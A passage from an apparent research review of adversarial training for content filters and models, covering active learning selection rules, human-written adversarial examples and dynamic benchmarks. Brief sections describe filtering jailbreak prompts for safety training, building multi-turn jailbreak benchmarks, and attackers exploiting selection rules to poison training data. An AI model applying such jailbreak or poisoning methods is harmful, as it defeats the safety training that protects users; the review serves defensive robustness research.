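| SVHN, VGG8, 10,000 | 71.0 / 21.6 | 84.0 / 23.7 | 81.8 / 23.2 | 81.3 / 28.2 | 81.4 / 29.8 | 84.0 / 35.9 |
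| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 25,000 | 66.7 / 29.4 | 70.1 / 32.2 | 78.1 / 35.5 | 70.0 / 35.7 | 69.4 / 35.3 | 69.5 / 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 25,000 | 71.7 / 32.0 | 72.7 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 36.9 | 75.3 / 37.4 | 75.0 / 38.7 | 73.1 / 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18, 25,000 | 71.8 / 32.2 | 74.5 / 34.5 | 74.5 / 33.7 | 73.3 / 36.8 | 74.7 / 37.9 | 73.2 / 42.7 |

Random choice gave better robustness than all ten existing rules in all six pairings. On accuracy, however, Core-set, DFAL and BALD (which picks examples that randomly thinned copies of the network disagree on) each beat random choice in five of the six. MCP, which spreads margin sampling across the boundaries between different pairs of classes, beat it in four, and plain entropy beat it only on MNIST.

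On SVHN, selecting by entropy gave higher accuracy than random choice without adversarial training (91% versus 88%), but lower accuracy under ARAL (71% versus 81%). A plausible reason is that selecting by entropy favors images the network can barely classify even before an attack. Attacking such an image may leave the network very little to learn from, and the training set contains few easy images to compensate.

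Developers want accuracy as well as robustness, and the paper's table is more favorable to DFAL on this combination than its summary is. On two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, DFAL lost at most half a point of robustness compared with random choice and gained 6 to 8 points of accuracy. It did much worse on Fashion-MNIST, though, and a developer who can label only once would not know in advance which result to expect.

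Guo and colleagues report that choosing examples at random produced significantly more robust networks in all 180 of their statistical tests. These tests appear to compare two selection rules round by round. Each round keeps all the labels from earlier rounds, so the rounds are far from independent and the very small p-values make the result look more certain than it is. The direction of the result is still hard to dispute, since it holds for every network at the end of the labeling budget.

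### Matching the pool

Guo and colleagues suspected that the informed rules failed because they draw an unrepresentative set of images. To check, they compared the spread of entropy scores in each selected batch with the spread in the whole pool. Across the 11 rules on SVHN, those with a larger mismatch tended to produce less robust networks. The correlation between mismatch and robustness was negative in every round, averaging −0.65 and reaching −0.84.

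Their remedy, *density-based robust sampling with entropy* (DRE), picks a batch with the same spread of entropy as the pool. It has four steps:

1. Use the current network to compute the entropy of every unlabelled input.
2. Sort the inputs into narrow bands by entropy.
3. Give each band a share of the batch equal to its share of the pool.
4. Pick that number of inputs at random from each band.

If the batch has room for n inputs, band j therefore supplies

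$$n_j = n \times \frac{\text{unlabelled inputs in band } j}{\text{all unlabelled inputs}}$$

People then label the batch, and ARAL continues as before. Suppose the marketplace pool holds 1,000 messages and the labellers have time for 20. The filter's entropy is below 0.3 for 850 messages, between 0.3 and 0.7 for 100, and above 0.7 for 50. DRE picks 17 from the lowest band, 2 from the middle and 1 from the top, whereas entropy sampling would take all 20 from the top band.

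The message about expensive windows has an entropy of 0.32, which puts it in the middle band. DRE gives it a 2 in 100 chance of selection, the same as the 20 in 1,000 chance under random choice. Apart from rounding, the two methods give equal chances for every message in the pool. DRE only removes the random variation in how many messages come from each band. A developer looking for a rare failure that occurs at rate p would still need about 1/p labels to find it.

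DRE did better, which is a little surprising given how close the two methods are. At the end of the budget, it was 1.1 to 3.8 points more robust than random choice in five of the six pairings and 0.4 points less robust in the other. A third of the way through the rounds, it was slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The researchers ran each experiment only three times, so some of the advantage may be chance.

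A second experiment adds to this doubt. The researchers started with networks already adversarially trained on all the training images. They used each rule to pick extra images from the test data, attacked those images and retrained the networks. DRE gave the most robust network in most comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST, with 4% of the test images, it raised robustness from 34.1% to 36.6%, while random choice lowered it to 28.4%. The two methods draw nearly the same mix of images, so the 8-point gap probably means that retraining gives very different results from one run to the next. The published robustness figures for two of the CIFAR-10 networks are also identical under every rule, which looks like a copying error.

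A representative sample is probably hard to beat when the attack is a small change to the pixels, but it is less clear that this applies to text. *Towards Exploring the Limitations of Active Learning*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, compared 15 selection rules on two image datasets and three text datasets, without adversarial training. On images, attacks succeeded up to 23 percentage points more often against networks trained on selected data than against those trained on all the data. There was no such gap on text. However, the text attacks only swapped words for synonyms or changed a letter or two, so they don't cover the complete rewordings that a determined attacker would try.

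### Asking people how far an input can change

ARAL assumes that one limit on the size of a change suits every image, but heavy noise that leaves a sharp photograph recognisable may make a blurry one meaningless. In *Improving Model Robustness by Adaptively Correcting Perturbation Levels with Active Queries*, Ning, Tao and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called AQPL, in which people set the limit for individual images.

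The method first gives every image a starting noise level. The network then classifies 50 noisy copies of each image. If the predictions vary widely, the noise is probably too strong for that image, and if they all agree, it is probably too weak. The method picks one batch from each extreme, with 100 images per batch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each selected image, an annotator views copies with noise rising from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01 and marks the level at which the content is only just recognisable. The network then trains with noise at that level.

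Ning and colleagues tested the trained networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with one fixed noise level classified 79.6% of corrupted images correctly, and adding the human corrections raised this to 82.0%. An existing method that adjusts the levels automatically scored 71.2% alone and 83.3% with the corrections. The corrections also raised that method's accuracy on clean images from 86.4% to 94.8%, recovering most of what it had lost. For one kind of noise on MNIST, however, the corrections slightly lowered the automatic method's accuracy, from 98.1% to 97.9%.

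Asking about randomly chosen images improved the network, but asking about images whose clean versions had the most uncertain labels worked poorly in most cases. Ning and colleagues suggest that if a network can't classify the clean image, adjusting the noise won't help it.

One answer in this scheme gives more information than an ordinary label because it settles the status of every copy in the series. To get the same benefit, a filter developer would have to show a labeller a threat in twenty increasingly veiled wordings and ask where it stops being a threat. This is difficult because rewordings have no natural order, unlike levels of noise. The remark about windows, for example, isn't obviously more or less veiled than the question about the dog. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it difficult to choose a level for non-visual data. Their experiments used random corruption,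 and they leave deliberate attacks to future work.

### Uncertainty sampling in the wrong place

Another advantage of random choice over uncertainty sampling is that it doesn't depend on what the model currently gets wrong. Xu and Kazantsev (2019) illustrate this in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions* with an experiment on an artificial dataset of points on a plane, with two possible labels and six clusters. All ten starting labels came from two clusters in the centre, one above the other, so the first model's boundary between them was nearly horizontal.

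The true boundary is diagonal. To learn it, the model needs labels from two other clusters, in the upper-right and lower-left corners. Both are far from the horizontal line, so the model's predictions there are confident, and the layout implies that they are wrong. Uncertainty sampling instead selects points near the line, in the two central clusters. Labels from these points only confirm the distinction the model already makes between the upper and lower clusters. The method took 230 queries to reach 96.6% test accuracy, and 170 of them went to the two central clusters.

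These labels added more data but did not cover new kinds of examples. The equivalent for the marketplace filter would be spending months labelling borderline remarks about repair costs while the filter passes questions about pets with high confidence.

Xu and Kazantsev chose the starting labels to mislead, so 170 out of 230 shows how badly uncertainty sampling can perform but is weak evidence of how it usually performs. Still, the starting data for a real filter is rarely a fair sample of its failures, because developers tend to start with the attacks they already know about. This is close to starting with two clusters out of six.

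A rule that used information beyond the current boundary escaped this problem much sooner. It estimated how much each candidate would improve the model's performance on a separate set of 53 labelled points, drawn at random from the whole pool. It needed far fewer labels in total than uncertainty sampling, even counting those 53. But on two real datasets, the practical versions of this rule did not consistently beat simpler rules. The separate set is useful only if it contains examples of the failure being sought. If one message in 10,000 is a veiled threat, 53 random messages will almost certainly include none.

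### Data chosen for one model and used by another

Developers replace their models more often than their data. A training set chosen by active learning reflects the uncertainties of the model used to choose it, and a later model may be uncertain about different examples. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this on text. They used one model to choose training data by uncertainty sampling, trained a second model on that data, and compared it with the same kind of model trained on a random sample of the same size.

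The classification experiments used four datasets and three types of model: a support vector machine, a convolutional neural network and a recurrent neural network. According to the published averages, with 20% of the pool labelled, models did better with data they had chosen themselves than with random data in 10 of 12 cases. With data chosen by a different type of model, they did better than with random data in only 10 of 24 cases. On film reviews, for instance, the recurrent network reached 67.2% accuracy with random data and 65.1% with data chosen by the support vector machine.

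Most of the differences were only a point or two in either direction. Transfer worked better on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, where data chosen by another model was never worse than random data. Lowell and colleagues conclude that the modest, unreliable gains may not justify tying a training set to one model.

In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) returned to the question with newer models, transferring data between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models with similar designs that had already been trained on large amounts of text. Across 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule and model pair, the chosen data was better than random data in 40, worse in 17 and not clearly different in 15. When they ignored the first 500 labels, the chosen data was clearly worse in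 only 5.

The selection rule made a large difference. Entropy accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity, accounted for 2 and succeeded in 20 of its 24 combinations. Jelenić and colleagues speculate that entropy selects inputs from one patch of the boundary at a time, because an uncertain input usually has uncertain neighbours, and that different models begin with different patches. BADGE, they suggest, samples along the whole boundary from the start, and the boundary as a whole differs less between models. This explanation fits the A-and-B problem with the two messages about repair bills.

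Similar designs don't guarantee a successful transfer. On the name-finding task, *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that neither BERT nor ELECTRA could replace the other in choosing data, even though they are similar in size and ability.

All of these experiments measured ordinary accuracy. A set of adversarial examples may depend even more on the model that people collected it against, since it consists of that model's mistakes. For a developer who expects to replace a filter within a year, the transfer results favour a varied set over one concentrated on examples the current model is uncertain about.

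### Whether simulations are too harsh or too kind

Selection rules often fail to beat random choice, and either the rules or the simulations may be at fault. Margatina and Aletras give arguments for both explanations.

Margatina and Aletras see two ways in which a simulation could make active learning look worse than it is. Researchers often clean a dataset before publishing it, and the cleaned examples may be so alike that a random sample is as good as any other. Other datasets contain junk, such as examples with wrong labels, and uncertainty sampling selects these because no model can predict them. In a real project, somebody could throw the junk away, but a simulation trains on it. In support of this second explanation, Margatina and Aletras cite Snijders and colleagues (2023), who found that uncertainty sampling did poorly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another,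 but beat random choice after they removed the outliers from the pool.

A simulation can also make a selection method look better than it would be in practice. Researchers often use the hidden labels to give the first model a balanced starting set, which a developer with an unlabelled pool can't do. Test data usually comes from the same period as the training data, whereas real inputs change over time. Researchers also usually evaluate the same model that chose the data, which avoids the transfer problem.

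Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations are more likely to underestimate active learning than to overestimate it. Their case is reasonable for ordinary classification. For adversarial training, the assumptions that favor active learning seem to be a more serious problem. Harmful messages are rare, so starting with a balanced set is a large advantage, and attackers deliberately change their methods. The cleaning argument is also weaker here. Guo and colleagues found that the informed rules beat random choice on accuracy but lost to it on robustness in the same image collections, so the images were evidently not all interchangeable.

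### Selection in the safety training of language models

Recent work has applied similar ideas to *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) describes a filter for training data that needs no human labels. The researchers began with 20,000 jailbreak prompts and had a model answer each one four times. A scoring function rated the answers, and the researchers kept a prompt only if its best and worst scores differed by at least a set amount:

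$$\max_j R(r_j) - \min_j R(r_j) \ge \delta$$

Here r₁ to r₄ are the four answers, R is the score and δ is the threshold. The filter is useful because the training method compares a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

This filter is similar to uncertainty sampling, but it uses variation between answers instead of entropy, and it has the same weakness. If a jailbreak works every time, all four answers are bad, their scores barely differ, and the filter discards the prompt. The model then gets no training on the attacks that work on it most reliably. A developer could reduce the problem by generating more answers or by adding a good answer written by a person.

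Active learning can also help produce the attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) used a cycle of generating, judging, selecting and retraining to build a large collection of jailbreaks that take several messages. The collection is a benchmark for testing models, so it doesn't show which examples are best for training. No published study appears to have repeated, for language models, Guo and colleagues' comparison of many selection rules against random choice with the same budget for each. For now, the evidence that random choice is best for robustness comes from experiments on small images.

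### Attacks that are not in the pool

In every simulation described here, the pool was complete before the search began. Guo and colleagues chose which ordinary photographs to label, and a program with a fixed method then attacked them. The test attacks differed in technique, but all made small changes to pixels. The attacker could not rotate the picture or start from a different one.

The simulations can therefore rank rules for choosing what to label from known material, but they can't show whether any rule would help a developer find a new kind of attack, because the pool contained none and finding one would not have improved any test score.

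In ARAL, one human label covers an image and every altered copy of it, but each free rewording of a text needs its own label. A selection rule that needs few labels for photographs could therefore need many for text.

The people a filter is meant to stop can also add data to a real pool. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit a selection rule to get poisoned data into the training set. Simulations with a fixed pool include neither these attackers nor the more ordinary ones who think of something new. Testing for either kind requires people who are trying to make the model fail.

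## Controlled experiments with people who write examples to fool a model

Several research groups have paid online workers to write examples meant to fool a live model, then trained new models on those examples. In the most informative experiments, a second group of workers writes examples for the same task without a model to fool. Comparing the two sets shows whether trying to fool a model produces better training examples than similar people would write otherwise. The two largest experiments of this kind had different results.

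### The first rounds

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a filter to catch messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone you just met online. The first version was the language model BERT, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write offensive messages that the filter would let through. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. The researchers retrained the filter after every 1,000 examples. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

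The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no model to fool, and trained filters on them. They scored each filter by F1, a number out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. On adversarial test messages, filters trained on three rounds of adversarial data scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for those trained on ordinary data. The filters trained on adversarial data scored lower on ordinary offensive messages (83.7 versus 88.0) and on Wikipedia comments (78.0 versus 82.1).

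The adversarially trained filter scored lower on the Wikipedia comments because it raised more false alarms. It caught 86% of the offensive comments, compared with 82% for the other filter, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, compared with 82% for the other filter. Some of this difference may come from the filters' cut-offs, which the researchers tuned on different validation data. A developer who worries most about missed threats might still prefer the adversarially trained filter.

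Training on all three rounds made the filter much harder to fool with single messages, but it was still weak against replies in a conversation, which the rounds didn't include. Workers who attacked it with such replies scored 2.89 on average, well above the 1.6 that workers in the third round had scored with single messages against the previous version. One worker answered someone who loved reading by saying that menus don't count, which is only an insult in context.

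In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had workers write examples over three rounds for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of the workers' examples in the first round and 8.1% in the second. The rate rose slightly to 8.6% in the third round, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. Workers took an average of about 3 minutes per confirmed failure in the first round, 6 in the second and 5 in the third.

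They also replaced part of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples, keeping the total size the same. Accuracy on adversarial examples from the first round rose from 45% to 73%, and accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. However, the ordinary examples came from older datasets, one of which uses short image captions as its passages. The adversarial examples used longer passages, so some of the gain may have come from the passages rather than the attempts to fool the model. To separate these effects, researchers need to have people write examples about the same passages with and without a model to fool.

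### A randomised trial

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) recruited 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions, and randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a worker wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text.

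Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. A separate group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were invalid, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

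The three groups wrote about 50,000 questions each. To compare them, the researchers kept only passages with at least one question that had fooled the model, and built three training sets of equal size. Suppose workers trying to fool BERT wrote five questions about a passage on a lighthouse, and three succeeded. The first training set gets those three questions. The second gets three of the five, drawn at random whether or not they succeeded. The third gets three random questions about the same passage from the group that worked without a model. In total, each BERT training set had about 11,300 questions, and each ELECTRA set had about 14,600.

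The researchers then trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each set and tested the models on three adversarial test sets from an earlier study and on 12 other question-answering datasets. The table averages the published scores for RoBERTa trained on the BERT sets. Each score is the percentage of questions where the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Three adversarial test sets | 12 other datasets |
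|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random questions from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Questions written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data plus fooling questions | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data plus random questions from the same writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data plus questions written without a model | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's average by more than 8 points on the adversarial sets but lowered it by 6 points on the other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues report that BERT itself did significantly better with ordinary questions on 9 of the 12 datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. Questions written to fool ELECTRA were no better than ordinary ones for training ELECTRA itself, even on the adversarial test sets.

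The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on questions written to fool a model and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. DROP's own questions were also written to fool a model, so the advantage carried over to other researchers' test set, but only to one built by the same kind of process.

Comparing training sets of equal size also leaves out a difference in cost. The group attacking BERT wrote 50,000 questions to get about 13,600 that fooled it, counting the validation and test sets. The group with no model also wrote 50,000, and a developer could have trained on all of them. Writing questions without a model therefore did better per dollar than it appears to in the table.

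### What failed attempts are worth

The random questions let the researchers separate two effects of putting a model in the loop: people write differently when they are trying to fool a model, and the researchers keep only the questions that succeed. Random and fooling questions come from the same writers, passages and pay scheme, so comparing them shows the effect of keeping only successes. Comparing random questions with ordinary ones shows the effect of trying to fool the model.

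For RoBERTa, the whole gain on the adversarial sets came from having people try to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. Training on a random sample of their questions raised scores on those sets by 9 points compared with training on ordinary questions, and lowered scores on the other datasets by only about 1 point. Training only on the questions that fooled the model added nothing on the adversarial sets and lowered scores on the other datasets by almost 5 more points. Kaushik and colleagues found the same general pattern across models and concluded that the adversarial process may matter more than its success.

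The two sets overlap heavily. On average, 3.3 of the five questions for each training passage fooled BERT, so at least two thirds of the randomly drawn questions should have fooled it too. Replacing at most a third of a fooling-only set with failed attempts was therefore enough to recover those 5 points.

Including failed attempts probably restores kinds of questions that are lost when only those that fooled the model are kept. In validation sets of about 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers learned to avoid them, and the selection then removed most of the date questions they still wrote. The remaining training data therefore contained few "when" questions, which are otherwise very common.

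Wrong labels may also contribute. A worker who highlights the wrong answer will usually "fool" a model that gives the right one. Suppose writers mislabel 5 questions out of 100 and the model fails on 20 of the other 95. Then 5 of the 25 apparent successes, or 20%, are mislabelled, compared with 5% of all the questions. If a better model fails on only 5 of the 95, half of the apparent successes are mislabelled. Kaushik and colleagues checked only a fifth of their questions, so some wrong labels probably remained, but they didn't measure their effect.

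Nie and colleagues found that, with training sets of equal size, examples that two or more people had confirmed as model failures were much more useful than unconfirmed ones. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the confirmed examples had more reliable labels, and the adversarial test sets contained only confirmed failures, which favours training data of the same kind. A developer can reasonably draw on both results by having labellers check every attempt and keeping even those that did not fool the model, such as the veiled threats that the marketplace filter blocked.

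### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik's writers attacked models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if a project kept retraining its model for much longer. Doing this over a broad range of topics would take years, so they used only ten passages from old books, including one about yellow fever experiments and one about a badly made squirrel cage. With so little material, a model could improve quickly from one round to the next.

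The task was a simpler version of natural language inference, in which a passage either makes a statement definitely true or doesn't. One group wrote statements with no model. A second tried to fool a *static* model, which stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool a *dynamic* model, which was retrained after every round on everything its group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 in each of 20 rounds. The groups worked in parallel, each with 104 to 121 workers, and nobody could join more than one. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, so this experiment is weaker than Kaushik's in that respect.

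At least three other workers labelled each statement. The researchers kept it if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after a dispute. This left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group. Workers fooled the static model at about the same rate throughout, but fooled the dynamic model less often as it improved.

For the main test, the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same passages, without a model, and removed 21 that confused too many workers. They trained a separate RoBERTa on each group's data. The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but then its gains levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies roughly 79%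 for ordinary data, while people scored 93.2%. The model trained on static data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

The gain was smaller when the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data, the same ranking as with the older model.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the training sets themselves, first cutting all three to the same size.

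| Measure | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Labels guessed correctly without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
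| Statements reusing the passage's words that are true | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure *artefacts*, patterns that let a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that can predict a label without seeing the passage must be relying on how workers phrase true and untrue statements. Statements from both adversarial groups contained fewer of these clues. Their truth was also less closely linked to whether they reused the passage's words, so a model trained on them would gain less from using word overlap as a shortcut.

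The similarity row shows why retraining may help. The statements written against the static model were slightly more alike than those written with no model, while the dynamic group's were clearly less alike. A trick that fools a frozen model keeps working, so writers have little reason to look for another. In the marketplace example, a writer facing a frozen filter could earn bonuses all week from remarks about expensive windows. Retraining stops that trick from working, so the writer has to find a different one. But statement length and vocabulary are only rough evidence of coverage, and the researchers didn't count distinct kinds of failure.

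Dynamic examples cost about twice as much each, mainly because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues argue that dynamic examples were still better value in the long run because the gains from adding ordinary examples had levelled off. A developer who can afford only a few hundred examples has less reason to pay more for dynamic ones.

### How long retraining keeps helping

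Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed an idealised version of this process. Suppose training can always bring a model's error down to a share ε of whatever data it is trained on. The first model gets a share ε of inputs wrong, and writers find all those mistakes. The second training set is half original inputs and half mistakes. Since the second model's error is at most ε on the whole set, it is at most 2ε on the half made up of mistakes. The share of all inputs that both models get wrong is therefore at most

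$$\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2$$

For an ε of 5%, that is 0.5%. After a third round, a majority vote of the three models has an error proportional to ε², because the vote is wrong only when at least two models make the same mistake.

More rounds don't improve this guarantee. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds after the third, there are cases in which the error stays on the order of ε², because later models forget what earlier ones had learned. They also show that when some labels are wrong, the data increasingly concentrates on mislabelled inputs, as in the example with 100 questions. A more complicated design that combines several of these processes can reach an error proportional to ε³.

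The 20-round experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that bad cases exist. Dinan and colleagues' results show slight signs of forgetting, since their third filter scored 62.1 on second-round attacks and their second filter scored 64.4, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A developer can check for forgetting by testing each new version of a filter on the attacks that earlier versions had learned to block.

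### Why the two experiments disagree

Kaushik's group ran one round and Wallace's group ran 20, which may explain why their results differ. Wallace's experiment tested this directly for its ten passages, and ordinary data led early but fell behind later under otherwise identical conditions. But the number of rounds can't explain everything. Wallace's static group attacked a model that never changed, much as Kaushik's writers did, yet its data still finished ahead of ordinary data. Volume doesn't explain this either, because the static group had about 7,100 examples, fewer than the 11,300 in Kaushik's smaller training sets.

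The breadth of topics may matter more. Wallace's final training sets had about 700 statements per passage, while Kaushik's had three or four questions for each of more than 3,000 passages. After hundreds of statements about the same passage, people writing without a model may run out of obvious things to say, and having easy examples rejected would then push writers towards new ones. Questions about thousands of different passages are already varied, even without a model. This would explain why even a static model helped in Wallace's experiment but not in Kaushik's, but neither experiment tested this by varying the number of passages.

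The choice of test set matters. In the randomised trial, the same model did better on adversarial test sets and worse on most others. The experts wrote their test set without a model, but they were trying to make it challenging, and some of them study the shortcuts that language models take. Their statements may therefore resemble adversarial examples more than those in an ordinary dataset do.

Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two datasets unrelated to the ten passages. The models trained on ordinary, static and dynamic data all scored about the same as the model they had started from. The 26% reduction in errors therefore applies to new statements about familiar passages, and these tests showed no benefit beyond them. Kaushik's models did not have the advantage of familiar passages, because most of their test passages came from other sources.

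There is also direct evidence for mixing in ordinary data. RoBERTa trained on the original 23,100 questions plus the random adversarial ones scored less than 1 point below RoBERTa trained on the equivalent mix with ordinary questions on the 12 datasets, and 8 points above it on the adversarial sets. Mixing helped much less with the fooling-only questions, which still left RoBERTa more than 5 points behind on the 12 datasets. Adding them to the original data lowered RoBERTa's average on those datasets from the 46.6 it reached with the original data alone.

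Other experiments also support mixing adversarial and ordinary data. RoBERTa trained only on adversarial data from Nie and colleagues scored 83.5% on a standard inference test, compared with 92.6% when the training set also included ordinary data. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found that adding 2,000 ordinary questions to 2,000 adversarial ones slightly improved results on ordinary questions. All the models in the 20-round experiment had already been trained on three large ordinary datasets, which may be why none of them got worse on unrelated tests. The researchers didn't run a version without that earlier training.

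Label checking is another possible explanation, which neither experiment tested. Wallace's group had several people label every statement, while Kaushik's group checked a sample. If mistaken labels were common among the fooling questions, better checking would have narrowed the gap.

The adversarial tests are probably more relevant to a safety filter, since attackers also write messages to get past it. Ordinary messages still matter because false alarms annoy users and create work for moderators. The experiments suggest keeping ordinary data in the mix, checking labels thoroughly and retraining often. The 20-round experiment updated its model about once a day, much more often than Redwood did in its injury project. Even with these steps, a filter may still miss an attack on a topic that the people writing its training examples never considered.

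### Whether the results apply to current models

The models in both experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and are far weaker than current language models. It is unclear how stronger models would change the results. In the randomised trial, training on the fooling questions instead of ordinary ones lowered BERT's average on the 12 datasets by about 10 points, but RoBERTa's by only 6. A lopsided training set may therefore harm better models less.

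It is harder to write examples that fool a stronger model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions against three models of increasing strength, collecting 12,000 questions for each. Workers fooled BiDAF, the weakest, on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for other people to answer, and models trained on them did worse on ordinary questions. With a current model, a developer would probably pay more for each success and find it harder to confirm that the model was wrong. Tools that help writers could offset some of the cost.

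Adversarial data may remain useful after the model it was written against is replaced, though, at least when the new model is only a modest improvement. Bartolo and colleagues took the questions that RoBERTa couldn't answer after ordinary training and tested it on them again after training on adversarial data. Training on questions written against BiDAF gave RoBERTa an F1 score of 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it got from training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

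A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that repeat the comparison with current language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that training Llama 2-chat 7B on attacks greatly reduced the success of 300 held-out attacks, with a 0.5% drop in helpfulness. But a program wrote those attacks, and the model was already old by 2025. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human and machine-written data for further training, and finds that human data can weaken a model's existing safety training much more than machine-written data. Because it compares people with machines, it can't show whether giving human writers a live model to attack would improve their examples.

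## Experiments on helping writers and on multiplying their examples by machine

As models improve, writers take longer to find each failure. A developer can give writers better tools, or use a program to turn the failures they find into many more training examples.

### Suggestions while writing

*Models in the Loop* reports the largest experiment on a writing tool. Online workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. A language model suggested questions, which workers could use, edit, replace with another suggestion or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 checked questions for each version. In 16 versions, workers earned a bonus for every question that fooled ELECTRA, which had already been trained on adversarial questions and was unusually hard to fool.

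The tool ranked its suggested questions by how probable the question was, by how unsure ELECTRA was of its answer, or by how badly ELECTRA answered. In some versions, the tool also suggested which part of the passage to use as the answer. The table compares several versions, all with suggestions from a model trained on adversarial questions. The last column shows the average F1 score on three adversarial test sets for a new ELECTRA trained on that version's questions.

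| What the writer had | Seconds per question | Fooling rate | Minutes per confirmed failure | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to fool, no suggestions | 57 | 0.6% | 192 | 31.0 |
| Model to fool, no suggestions | 62 | 1.9% | 81 | 38.0 |
| Probable questions suggested | 54 | 3.1% | 41 | 38.8 |
| Badly answered questions suggested | 64 | 6.3% | 21 | 37.5 |
| Probable questions and answers suggested | 39 | 5.6% | 16 | 40.2 |
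| Badly answered questions and answers suggested | 44 | 9.5% | 11 | 38.4 |

Suggested questions made the workers more successful but not reliably faster. Workers clearly saved time only when answers were suggested too. A filter developer can probably expect only the higher success rate, because someone writing a veiled threat has no answer to highlight and already knows the correct label.

The trained models improved much less than the writers' success rates did. The best version raised the average score on adversarial tests by about 2 points. On a collection of question-answering datasets from other sources, all 15 versions that combined suggestions with a bonus produced models that scored lower (54.5 to 58.4) than the model from the bonus alone (58.8). Most of these differences are small, but they give no sign that suggestions broadened what the model learned.

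Fooling rate was also a poor guide to how useful the questions were. In one version without a bonus, the tool suggested questions that ELECTRA answered badly. Workers fooled ELECTRA on 4.0% of questions, twice as often as unassisted workers who were trying to fool it. But the model trained on their questions averaged only 30.5 on the adversarial tests, about the same as a model trained on ordinary questions. This fits Kaushik's randomised trial, where trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding. At a fooling rate of 1.9%, a set of 2,000 questions contains only about 37 successes, so most of its value probably comes from the failed attempts.

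### Editing with a program

Suggestions can also come from the attack programs that researchers use to test text classifiers. These programs typically replace words until the classifier changes its answer, often damaging the meaning. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) cites a study in which 90% of automated attacks changed the meaning or confused human readers.

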